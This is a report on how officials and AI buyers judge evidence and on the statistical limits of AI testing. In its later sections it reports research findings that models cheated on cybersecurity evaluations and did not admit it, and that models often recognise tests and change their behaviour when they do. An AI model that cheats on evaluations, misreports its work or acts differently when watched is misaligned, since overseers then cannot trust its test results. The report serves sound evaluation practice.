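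The two experiments differed in that Nakajima's officials chose a study to consult, while Spohn and colleagues' respondents chose a programme to recommend. Still, the contrast suggests that officials use sample size to judge a study when they have little else to go on, and mostly stop using it once they see an impressive result. Spohn and colleagues also found a halo effect, with respondents rating the research behind a programme as more trustworthy when the programme had a large effect, all else being equal. Only 0.7% of the people they emailed took part, and most participants were staff or junior managers, so the exact figures may not hold for senior officials.

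*Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. The politicians gave somewhat less credit to imprecise estimates and mere correlations, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the effect was large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a smaller experiment with more hopeful results, in which researchers showed 232 elected local policymakers in the United States strong or weak evidence on policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. But the strong evidence came from several large studies, and the weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. The politicians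 could tell these apart without statistics, whereas the larger experiment tested finer distinctions.

Officials also give weight to local advice. Vivalt's *How much do policymakers and policy practitioners weigh context and local expertise* describes an experiment in which officials and development bank staff chose between imaginary programmes to raise school enrolment. They valued a local expert's recommendation as much as 5 percentage points of extra enrolment, and a study from the same country about as highly. The Brazilian officials, by contrast, gave no more weight to trials from Colombia and Jamaica than to American ones. None of those trials took place in Brazil, so officials may care more about evidence from their own country than about evidence from a country with similar incomes.

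### Judging the size of a benefit

A large effect clearly attracts officials, but they find it hard to say how much more a larger one is worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 US federal employees, most of them in senior grades, for the highest cost at which they would fund various imaginary programmes. Each description gave the number of people reached, the outcome and how long the effect lasted. Toma and Bell multiplied these into person-years of benefit. A programme that reaches a million people, gets 10% of them to click on an advertisement, and leads one in 100 of those to join a health group for a year has an impact of

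1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years

The value officials put on a programme rose in proportion to its impact raised to the power of 0.33. *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, a summary from the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government unit that ran the survey, gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.45 for the exponent. Toma and Bell describe the result as a 33% rise in value when impact doubles, but that approximation suits only small changes, and doubling the impact raises the value by about 26%. Over the whole range they tested, a programme with a thousand times the impact was worth only about ten times as much to the officials.

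Two decision aids made officials more sensitive to impact. The first showed the highest-impact version of a programme beside a weaker version, and raised the exponent by 0.26. The second was a calculator that converted each possible total cost into an annual cost per person helped, and raised the exponent by 0.20. The calculator used only numbers that officials already had, so at least part of their original insensitivity must have come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Officials may also have had sound reasons to value a programme for something other than its reach, and value need not rise in exact proportion to impact.

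Both aids worked mainly by lowering the value officials put on weak programmes, and hardly changed how they valued the strongest ones. When officials compared programmes side by side, they easily saw which was better but were less able to judge how much better it was. Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive when they later assessed programmes without it. Toma and Bell tested the two aids together only on 500 members of the public, and the combination raised the exponent from 0.21 to about 0.60.

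The way researchers express an effect also influences recommendations. In Spohn and colleagues' eviction example, the rate started at 6% and had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation equals a fall of 1.5 percentage points, or 25%. Respondents were over 10 points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they read the percentage change than when they read the change in standard deviations or percentage points.

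### From a changed mind to a changed decision

Most of these experiments measured only opinions. Hjort and colleagues also measured policy, in a second experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors. They invited some of the mayors to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters for taxpayers. Attending made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to be using reminders 15 to 24 months later. In the group without an invitation, 32% were using them. The letters were cheap, easy to send and likely to bring in money, so this is probably close to the most that a briefing can achieve.

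Nakajima told some officials that researchers had estimated a sizeable benefit from urban charter schools, and gave others the same estimate with a short, plain account of how the lottery studies behind it worked. Both groups at first gave the estimate about 35% of the weight in their updated beliefs. Six weeks later, the weight had dropped to 7% among those who had seen only the number and to 20% among those who had also read the explanation. Although both groups had changed their beliefs, neither ranked charter schools significantly higher when advising their own agencies.

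Accountability alone may not make approvers read evidence more carefully. When Christensen and Moynihan required politicians to justify how they had evaluated policy information, the politicians relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the information. Briscese and List (2024) found that over-optimistic policymakers revised their views when a programme fell short, but then wanted less experimentation.

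### Hypotheses for AI evidence

The habits most likely to carry over to AI approvals are those that arise because the numbers are hard to interpret, since AI test results are at least as hard to interpret as programme evaluations. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. Officials choosing between programmes usually want the largest benefit, but someone approving an AI system also has to judge a small chance of serious harm, which none of these experiments tested. A supplier can also update an AI system the week after it is tested, whereas a programme stays roughly the same after its evaluation. The ideas below are therefore only hypotheses.

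Approvers will probably react too weakly to the number of test cases. A triage tool that made no serious errors in 60 cases could still make them in about 5% of cases, while one that made none in 6,000 could still make them in about 0.05%. Both suppliers can write "no serious errors", and approvers may find the two statements almost equally reassuring. Stating the number of cases should help more than giving a confidence interval alone, though probably not enough. A claim made "with 99% confidence" may also impress approvers more than the same data reported at 95%.

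If approvers behave like Spohn and colleagues' respondents, a high accuracy score, such as 98%, will make them think better of the test itself, including who ran it and how realistic it was. Showing them how the test was done before they see the score might reduce this effect, since officials paid more attention to sample size when they could not see the findings. For similar reasons, approvers will probably approve a system more often if told that it "halves the number of errors" than if told that it "cuts errors from 2% to 1%", though both describe the same improvement.

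Both decision aids could be adapted for approving AI tools. A calculator could turn a 5% error rate into 1,000 errors a year for a hospital with 20,000 patients, and a comparison could put the tool's record next to that of the nurses who do the job now. Toma and Bell's results suggest these aids would mainly make approvers more doubtful about weak systems. However, a supplier could make a mediocre system look good by comparing it with a worse one, so the approver, or someone independent of the supplier, should choose the comparison.

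A plain account of how the testing worked may matter most when weeks pass between the briefing and the vote, as often happens with boards. Even then, officials may give more weight to a respected local doctor's recommendation. That would be reasonable if the doctor had seen the tool used on the hospital's own patients, but much less so if the doctor had seen only the supplier's demonstration.

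## What do public buyers and hospital leaders rely on when they choose AI systems?

City and hospital staff have already bought many AI systems, and researchers have interviewed them, sat in on their meetings and read their paperwork. Most of the people in these studies prepare or advise on a decision that someone more senior signs. They judged real products, whereas the officials in the experiments mostly judged imaginary programmes. But none of these studies varied one piece of evidence while holding the rest fixed, so it is easier to tell what buyers looked at than what persuaded them.

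### What suppliers disclose

Many US local governments start with the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for suppliers about a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. It comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, and more than 300 public bodies use it. Suppliers must complete a sheet to join the coalition, which keeps a searchable public registry of them. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete, and leave each government to judge the quality of the answers.

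Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the sheets on four subjects, from 1 for little or no relevant information to 3 for substantive information. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 sheets scoring 3, but 22 sheets scored 1 on evaluation and testing.

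Twenty-one of the 39 sheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other suppliers gave a number, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing", without describing the test. None of the sheets reported results on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same test. An approver who checked the supplier's own document for details missing from a summary would often not find them there either.

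Some suppliers answered the question about performance by citing time savings. One reported that staff spent 70 to 90% less time writing reports. This figure is useful, but the tool could also help staff write wrong reports faster, and the figure doesn't measure how often that happens. Some buyers want this kind of answer. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that it mattered how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

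Agencies that needed further assurance often fell back on certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, or on ISO standards. These are reasonable evidence that a company is run competently, but no comparable certificate existed for a model's behaviour or bias.

Suppliers had several reasons for disclosing so little. Anything they send to a US public body may become public under freedom of information laws, which particularly worried small firms without lawyers. Suppliers also feared that competitors would copy their methods. Many had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and could not describe training data they had never seen. These reasons explain why suppliers withheld details of their methods and training data better than they explain why suppliers withheld error rates. An error rate doesn't show a competitor how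 to copy a product, but disclosing it might well lose the supplier sales.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet still works as the start of a conversation. One agency employee described a supplier that gave honest, imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. Even a vague answer, such as "staff review the outputs for bias", lets a buyer ask who reviews them and what they look for. The researchers advise governments to add audits, pilots or their own tests, and advise the coalition not to certify quality from the sheets alone. This defence is fair, but the conversation only helps buyers who know what to ask next.

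The scores measure what suppliers disclosed but not how buyers interpreted it, because experts read the sheets on the buyers' behalf. All the suppliers had chosen to deal with the coalition, and firms that avoid it may well disclose less.

In theory, suppliers should eventually start publishing their test results, but only if buyers can tell good results from bad ones and will turn down suppliers who provide none. The supplier with the best results gains by publishing them. Buyers then start to suspect everyone who hasn't, which gives the next-best supplier a reason to publish as well.

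### Whether officials can use the answers

Both conditions often failed in the seven US cities covered by *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 19 city employees. A privacy manager said that her department asked suppliers for their R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for, but had no idea what value would be good enough. The answer depends on the task, since an R-squared of 0.6 might be impressive for predicting how people behave but poor for predicting a building's electricity use. She and others wanted clear thresholds, but the groups that write procurement guidance had deliberately left each city to set its own. Some employees wanted an outside body to vet systems for them.

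In a formal purchase, a panel scores the written bids. In one city, ten evaluators gave each supplier 1 to 15 points under headings such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The city then invited the three leading candidates to give a live demonstration. Many employees learned what they knew about AI from sales staff, largely through demonstrations. One team buying a chatbot never discussed the risk of false answers with the supplier.

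Suppliers often refused to break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, or claimed that the information was proprietary. The outcome depended on whether reviewers could block a purchase. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and the official in charge rejected a product when its supplier called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead without the information. A rule about missing evidence may therefore help more than a course in statistics, because officials don't need technical knowledge to notice that a figure is missing.

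Many AI systems never reach a reviewer. Governments often skip the usual checks for free or donated tools, purchases below a spending limit, and contracts copied from another government. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI enters city governments by routes like these.

Checklists are a common way to make up for a lack of expertise. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied Canada's directive on automated decisions and a World Economic Forum guide, and spoke to officials who had seen such lists in use in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They compare these lists to a pilot's checklist, which helps a pilot fly more safely but doesn't enable a passenger to fly the plane. A generalist is likely to accept an answer that sounds plausible, while an expert would keep asking until the answer was satisfactory.

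Their example is a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The Canadian directive requires a test for unintended bias, and the supplier reports equal accuracy for Black and white defendants. Suppose the system is right about 80 people in every 100 in both groups. If all 20 errors among Black defendants overestimate their risk, and all 20 among white defendants underestimate it, the system is equally accurate for both groups but treats them very differently. The supplier's answer is true, and an official without training would probably mark the requirement as met.

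Zick and colleagues also had a Harvard research group look for answers that would satisfy the wording of the Forum's guide while defeating its purpose. For example, a supplier could claim that its algorithm is too complex to explain, when a simple model might be just as accurate. The group was only brainstorming, so the exercise shows that the guide has gaps but not how often suppliers exploit them. Some governments had expert units that could have spotted such answers, but officials said it was hard to get other agencies to ask these units for help.

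### How hospitals compare products

Hospitals usually have more technical staff, but some of the same difficulties appeared when the NHS bought AI for chest scans. In 2023, NHS England funded 12 regional networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, to choose and install these tools. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied ten of the networks, using 51 interviews, 57 observations of meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

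Before bidding, every supplier had to show that it met national requirements, including those of the medical devices regulator and a cybersecurity scheme. These requirements kept out unqualified firms, but they could not help a panel choose between bidders because every bidder had met them.

Each network received between four and nine bids. The panels scoring them included radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists, but some members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Suppliers sent so much supporting material, some of it very technical, that panel members risked missing key details. Some networks therefore asked members to score only the parts within their expertise.

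Written evidence still had some effect. Most of the winning tools had scored highest on quality, and independent scoring limited the influence of clinicians who preferred a supplier they already knew. Equity considerations rarely changed the choice, and some interviewees saw them as box-ticking. Ramsay and colleagues report that demonstrations on the hospitals' own imaging systems might have helped panels decide, because few suppliers had tailored their bids to local conditions.

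The ten networks chose only two of the 16 suppliers that bid. Because the networks shared specifications and sample questions, their agreement is weaker evidence of quality than ten independent choices would be, though those two suppliers may have been the best.

### When a demonstration outweighed a blind test

McLeod Health, a group of seven hospitals in the Carolinas, ran both a blind test and a demonstration of AI products, and a different product did better in each. In *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI*, Frost, Collier and colleagues (2026) describe how their own organisation chose an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Three doctors acted out 15 scripted consultations, with interruptions and relatives who contradicted each other, while the suppliers' software recorded them. Twenty-five evaluators then ranked the notes without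 knowing which software had written them. The three suppliers scored 57, 44 and 25 points. A fourth dropped out because of its price and contract terms.

The two leading suppliers then demonstrated their products inside the hospitals' patient record system. Nearly 20 doctors watched both demonstrations, and 90% of them preferred the second supplier. Technical reviewers agreed, partly because its product had more features, such as voice commands and help with billing codes. The group's leaders cancelled a planned side-by-side trial and chose the second supplier.

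They may have been right, since a scribe that fits badly into a doctor's day is not much use, even if its notes are good. But the doctors knew which supplier's product they were watching, and the suppliers' own staff played the clinician. The cancelled trial would have compared the products in everyday practice, which neither the scripts nor the demonstrations could do.

McLeod then ran a 90-day pilot of the chosen product with 49 clinicians, and the results contributed to senior leaders' decision to buy it for the whole group. Among the 23 clinicians who used the tool enough to be included in the analysis, time spent on notes fell by 28% and projected revenue rose by $2,629 per clinician per month. McLeod had picked participants from the 30% of doctors who were already most efficient at documentation, and the pilot had no comparison group. As with the FactSheets, the people deciding learned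 much more about time saved than about mistakes. The published results include no count of errors in the notes, although clinicians who answered a survey rated accuracy 7.5 out of 10.

### What local pilots add

A pilot can reveal faults that a supplier's own tests would miss. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that answers doctors' questions about patients' records at a university hospital in Brussels. The hospital's medical leadership authorised the assistant. Doctors from several specialties, who acted as champions for the record system, helped shape it and reviewed it in a one-hour demonstration before launch. During a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, users noticed that it left out pathology results because of how the hospital had indexed them.

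The pilot was much less informative about how often the assistant was wrong. Griot and colleagues set out to measure use rather than clinical outcomes, and 18 of the 28 doctors used the assistant daily. But doctors rated only 47 of 815 answers, 25 favourably and 22 unfavourably, and these voluntary ratings are too few to establish an error rate. The pilot also produced only 482 conversations. If a dangerous error occurs once in every 1,000 conversations, there is about a 62% chance that a pilot of that size won't contain one.

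Buyers also often have little time to assess a system. In *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, some clinicians said their hospitals had decided on AI scribes before they could assess them properly. In the American cities, employees often had to sign a contract before they could try a system, so any local evidence came after the decision. One city later had to invent its own measures to check a gunshot detector because the supplier provided neither results nor advice on how to get them.

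### Colleagues, institutions and familiar suppliers

Doctors also take an institution's backing as evidence. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore where AI sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. These doctors used the system but were not the people who approved it. Some said the institution's support made the system more credible, and many assumed somebody had tested it rigorously.

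Local tests in this case had found that the system flagged 93% of abnormal X-rays and correctly cleared 72% of normal ones, and a briefing on its performance reassured some of the doctors. They also valued colleagues' good experiences and an initial period in which they could watch the AI's results while radiologists reported as usual. Knowing that a radiologist would still read every X-ray mattered most to them. They trusted the software as part of this arrangement, so their trust doesn't support using it without radiologists.

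At McLeod, doctors also influenced leaders, who treated the doctors' votes as evidence. Doctors who had saved time persuaded their colleagues more effectively than formal training did. This can become circular if leaders approve a tool because doctors like it and doctors trust it because leaders approved it. An endorsement is worth something if at least one endorser has checked the tool's output against something reliable. An approver can find out by asking the tool's champions what they compared its output with.

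Companies that already supply a hospital seem to have an advantage too. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, of which 81% used AI. Three-quarters of the hospitals with AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their record system. After allowing for differences such as size and finances, hospitals that kept their patient records on software from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, and about 20 points more likely to use generative AI.

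Trust in a familiar company could explain this, but so could easier installation. The survey had no question about leaders' reasons. Chief executives received it with a request to have whoever knew most about the hospital's IT complete it, so we can learn little from it about how the executives themselves weigh evidence.

### A tentative ranking

None of these studies asked approvers to compare kinds of evidence, so the ranking below is a judgement based on what buyers and their advisers did. It leaves out price and expected savings, which matter in most purchases but don't show that a system works safely.

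| Rank | What approvers use | Main support | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeing the tool work, in a demonstration or pilot | City shortlists; McLeod's choice of scribe | Moderate; only McLeod had a blind test that pointed the other way |
| 2 | The opinion of colleagues and institutions | McLeod, Brussels and Singapore | Moderate for clinicians, weak for executives |
| 3 | Familiarity with the supplier | NHS clinicians; Epic's customers | Weak; convenience may explain much of it |
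| 4 | Certificates and regulatory approvals | NHS entry requirements; US agencies | Firm that buyers use them, weak on their rank |
| 5 | The supplier's own test results | FactSheets; interviews in US cities | Fairly firm for US local government, weak elsewhere |

Certificates rank low because they rarely help buyers choose between suppliers that all have them. But they can matter more than anything else in the table when they are a condition of entry, since a supplier without the required approvals can't give a demonstration.

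The evidence is also less independent than it may appear from the number of studies. Kuehnert and colleagues' study shares three authors with Johnson and colleagues' earlier one. People who had helped to introduce the tools wrote or co-wrote the accounts from McLeod, Brussels and Singapore. Hospitals that tried a tool and rejected it may also be less likely to publish. What counts most with buyers probably also depends on the purchasing rules. In the NHS, where panels had to score written bids against set criteria, the supplier's evidence on quality seems to have counted for more than it did in American city halls.

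## What can test results show, and how should their limits be stated?

Buyers can easily read too much into even a proper test result. Suppose a city wants an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about benefits. Staff test it on 1,000 questions drawn at random from those residents asked last year, and check the answers. They find no serious error, meaning an answer that could cost someone money they are entitled to or lead them to claim money they are not entitled to. The city expects 200,000 questions a year, so the approver needs to know how many serious errors a year would be consistent with this result.

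### What a clean result rules out

If the assistant's true rate of serious errors is p, it answers one question without a serious error with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.05%, a test of 1,000 questions would show no serious errors about 61% of the time. At 0.1%, this would happen 37% of the time, and at 1%, only about once in 23,000 tests.

By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the upper bound, which solves

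(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the "rule of three", which Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For the city, 3 ÷ 1,000 gives an upper limit of 0.3%, or about 600 serious errors a year. The true number might be 20, or none, and the test can't show which.

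With the 5% convention, the method sets the ceiling too low in at most one test in 20. A city that wanted 99% confidence would get a higher ceiling from the same answers, about 0.46% or 920 errors a year. If the staff had found some errors, they would look for the error rate at which that many errors or fewer would turn up only 5% of the time.

| Questions tested | Serious errors found | Upper bound | Most errors a year |
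|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | about 600 in 200,000 |
| All 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | about 1,260 in 200,000 |
| The 40 in Portuguese | 0 | 7.2% | about 580 in 8,000 |

The Portuguese row assumes that Portuguese speakers will ask 4% of next year's questions, the same share as in the test. Nearly all of the 600 errors that the overall result allows could therefore be in answers to Portuguese speakers. To get the same 0.3% bound for this group, the city would have to test 1,000 questions in Portuguese.

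Some errors, such as revealing the address of someone who has fled a violent partner, are so harmful that even a handful a year would be too many. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists how many error-free tests it takes to show that an error rate is below a given level: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. For 1 in 100,000, Kaur gives 299,572, which is about a year and a half of the city's questions. For a rate that low, the city needs another kind of evidence, for example that the assistant has no access to addresses.

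A clean result is still strong evidence about common errors. Kaur calculates how much more likely such a result becomes when a system's error rate is halved. The city's result is about 150 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.6 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. For rates near 1 in 100,000, halving the rate makes practically no difference. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who consider safety tests close to worthless, and wants developers to state which claims a test was large enough to support.

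For rare harms, one failure that testers can reproduce is usually more informative than a test that finds no failures. The failure proves that the system can fail in that way, while a system that passes the test may still fail later.

All these figures are reliable only if the test resembles real use, the questions are independent and the scorers are right. The assistant must also stay the same and behave with residents as it does in the test. If any of these conditions isn't met, more tests of the same kind don't help, because they have the same flaw.

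### Questions the test left out

An AI system that makes no errors on one set of questions could still make any number on another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users. Requests in the collections were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The collections are meant to resemble attacks, so their difference from users' messages doesn't show that they resemble attacks poorly. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

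The city avoided much of this problem by using real questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a similar approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

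The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got it right in 7. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was for a form of cheating that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the forecast rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as in the tools the model could use. The 21-fold error is much larger than the roughly twofold difference between 0.3% and 0.63%, and no upper bound would have revealed it.

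The city's test used questions that people asked human staff last year, but they may ask software different things or word their questions differently. They may also ask follow-up questions, which the test did not include. If 5% of next year's questions are about a new housing benefit, the test will not have covered those 10,000 questions. If the assistant got a tenth of them seriously wrong, it would make 1,000 serious errors on that subject alone, well above the supposed ceiling of 600.

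Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to behave unexpectedly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-horizon model internally saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group.

### A thousand tests or a hundred

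Because the city drew its questions at random, each one counts as a separate test. Testers can lose this advantage without noticing. Suppose staff had written 100 questions and used software to produce ten differently worded versions of each. If the assistant always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the city has run only 100 separate tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%.

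Usually the overlap is only partial. Statisticians then divide the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ measures how strongly errors on them go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 1,000 tests are then worth about 526, and the bound is roughly 0.57%.

A similar confusion arises when testers ask a chatbot the same question several times, which they often do because its answers vary. Kaur's example is the model card, or published description, of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic gave it 328 test prompts, five times each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses out of the 1,640 total, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the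 rate per response, which matters more to users.

### What counts as an error

The city's count of zero serious errors also depends on how the scorers recognised one. The easiest method is to compare each answer with the one a clerk gave last year, but an assistant that repeated a clerk's mistake would then pass. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that testers often compare AI with existing human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. Such a comparison can show that the assistant is no worse than the clerks, but not that either gives correct answers.

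Scorers can also miss errors. The city can check by planting answers it knows are seriously wrong. If the scorers catch 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%, or 750 errors a year. Kaur recommends a comparable check for tests of dangerous abilities: running the test on a model known to have the ability and seeing how often it succeeds. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the results.

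Some systems get a good score without doing the task properly. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. Some looked up answers online, and others probed the software that ran the test. When asked, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the detection software may have missed some.

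The benefits assistant could get an unfair advantage on the test without breaking any rule. If the files it searches include last year's correspondence, it can find the clerk's original reply to a test question and copy it. It won't be able to do that with next year's questions, because no clerk will have answered them yet. Before the test, somebody has to check that the assistant can't access those files.

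### After an update

A test result applies to the version that staff tested. The assistant's supplier may have built it on another company's model, and Lee and colleagues point out that such models can change without the knowledge or control of the organisation using them. The assistant also changes when someone edits its instructions or the city replaces the benefit rates it looks up.

Suppose the test had found two serious errors, and the supplier corrected both and ran the same 1,000 questions again without a mistake. The bound would not fall from 0.63% to 0.3%, because the supplier would have adjusted the assistant to those questions. To justify a smaller figure, the city would need to test the repaired assistant on a new random sample of questions that the supplier hasn't seen.

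A system needs testing with another 1,000 questions when it gets a new underlying model, but hardly after a minor correction to a web link. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that evidence sufficient for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

### Systems that suspect a test

Some AI models recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release testing. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2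 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

A model can notice a test and behave no differently, so the 96% doesn't show how far the results were off. Anthropic came closer to measuring this in November. It examined transcripts of its audits with tools that read a model's internal activity, and scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did both in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is sound, because an approver can't correct a test result without knowing which way it is wrong.

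Models may behave better when they are being tested, and a small experiment supports this concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating, and the model took it in 34% of attempts. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task.

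OpenAI found the opposite in a larger study. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 23% of the real ones.

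The results depended on what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was testing whether they would heed the warning, they heeded it in 61.3% of attempts. When they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, they heeded it in only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, whereas telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved the results a long way in opposite directions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they fail.

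Counting how often models write that they suspect a test also won't show how often they adjust their behaviour because of that suspicion. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* is about models that adjust to a suspected test without mentioning it, which anyone who reads only their output will miss.

Most of this research concerns powerful models in tests of safety or honesty. A benefits assistant is probably less likely to treat an ordinary question about child support as a test. Replaying real questions reduces the risk further. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models treated conversations as possible tests about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests. But a test copy of the city's system filled with claimants called "Test Person 1" could still reveal the test. The best check is for officers to score a random sample of live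 answers after launch and compare the error rate with the one from the test.

### What a proof leaves out

Formal verification avoids the sampling problem, but the property that engineers prove can itself have gaps. In the robo-adviser example from Tausch and colleagues, the rule that cautious customers get low-risk portfolios is only half of the property. The other half is

∀x: RiskSeeking(x) → PossiblyHighRisk(f(x))

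or in words, customers who like risk may get risky portfolios. The accompanying text promises more, namely that only customers who say they are comfortable with risk will get a risky portfolio. But neither half places any restriction on a customer who is neither cautious nor keen on risk. Unless the two categories cover everyone, the software could give that customer a risky portfolio and the proof would still hold.

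The same thing could happen in the city, where the assistant might pass each claimant's details to a small program that decides eligibility. Engineers could prove that this program never approves anyone whose income is above the limit, though nobody is likely to prove much about the assistant's free-flowing answers. The proof would cover millions of combinations of income, age and household size that no tester would try.

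The proof would not cover people whom the program wrongly turns away, because a program that refused everybody would satisfy the stated property. It also would not cover details outside the defined inputs. If a resident types "about 300 a week, more at Christmas" and the chatbot passes on 300 a month, the program will correctly apply the rule to the wrong figure. The proof also relies on a model of the world, which here includes the income limit. If the council raises the limit in April and nobody updates the program, the proof will still be valid but some decisions will be wrong.

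An approver should ask for a plain sentence about what the proof guarantees, along with the range of inputs it covers and the facts it relies on. The city still needs tests for the rest of the system.

### What the record must contain

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for reporting tests that find no failures. Several entries are too technical for an approver, but most of the information already exists when the test ends, so developers would mainly need to write it down, which they seldom do. In nine public documents about leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

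A reader needs those two numbers even when the reported error rate is 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% doesn't show that there were no failures if the developer gives neither the number of tests nor the rounding rule. Four errors in the city's 1,000 answers would be 0.4%, which rounds to 0%. The paper adds that developers who report a count need to state the sampling rule, the behaviour under test and the criterion for an error.

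A verification record for the city could look like this.

| Entry | What the city writes |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2.4, with the underlying model, instructions and benefit rates in use on 3 March |
| Requirement | No serious error, as defined in writing before the test |
| Questions | Random draw from all questions that residents asked last year |
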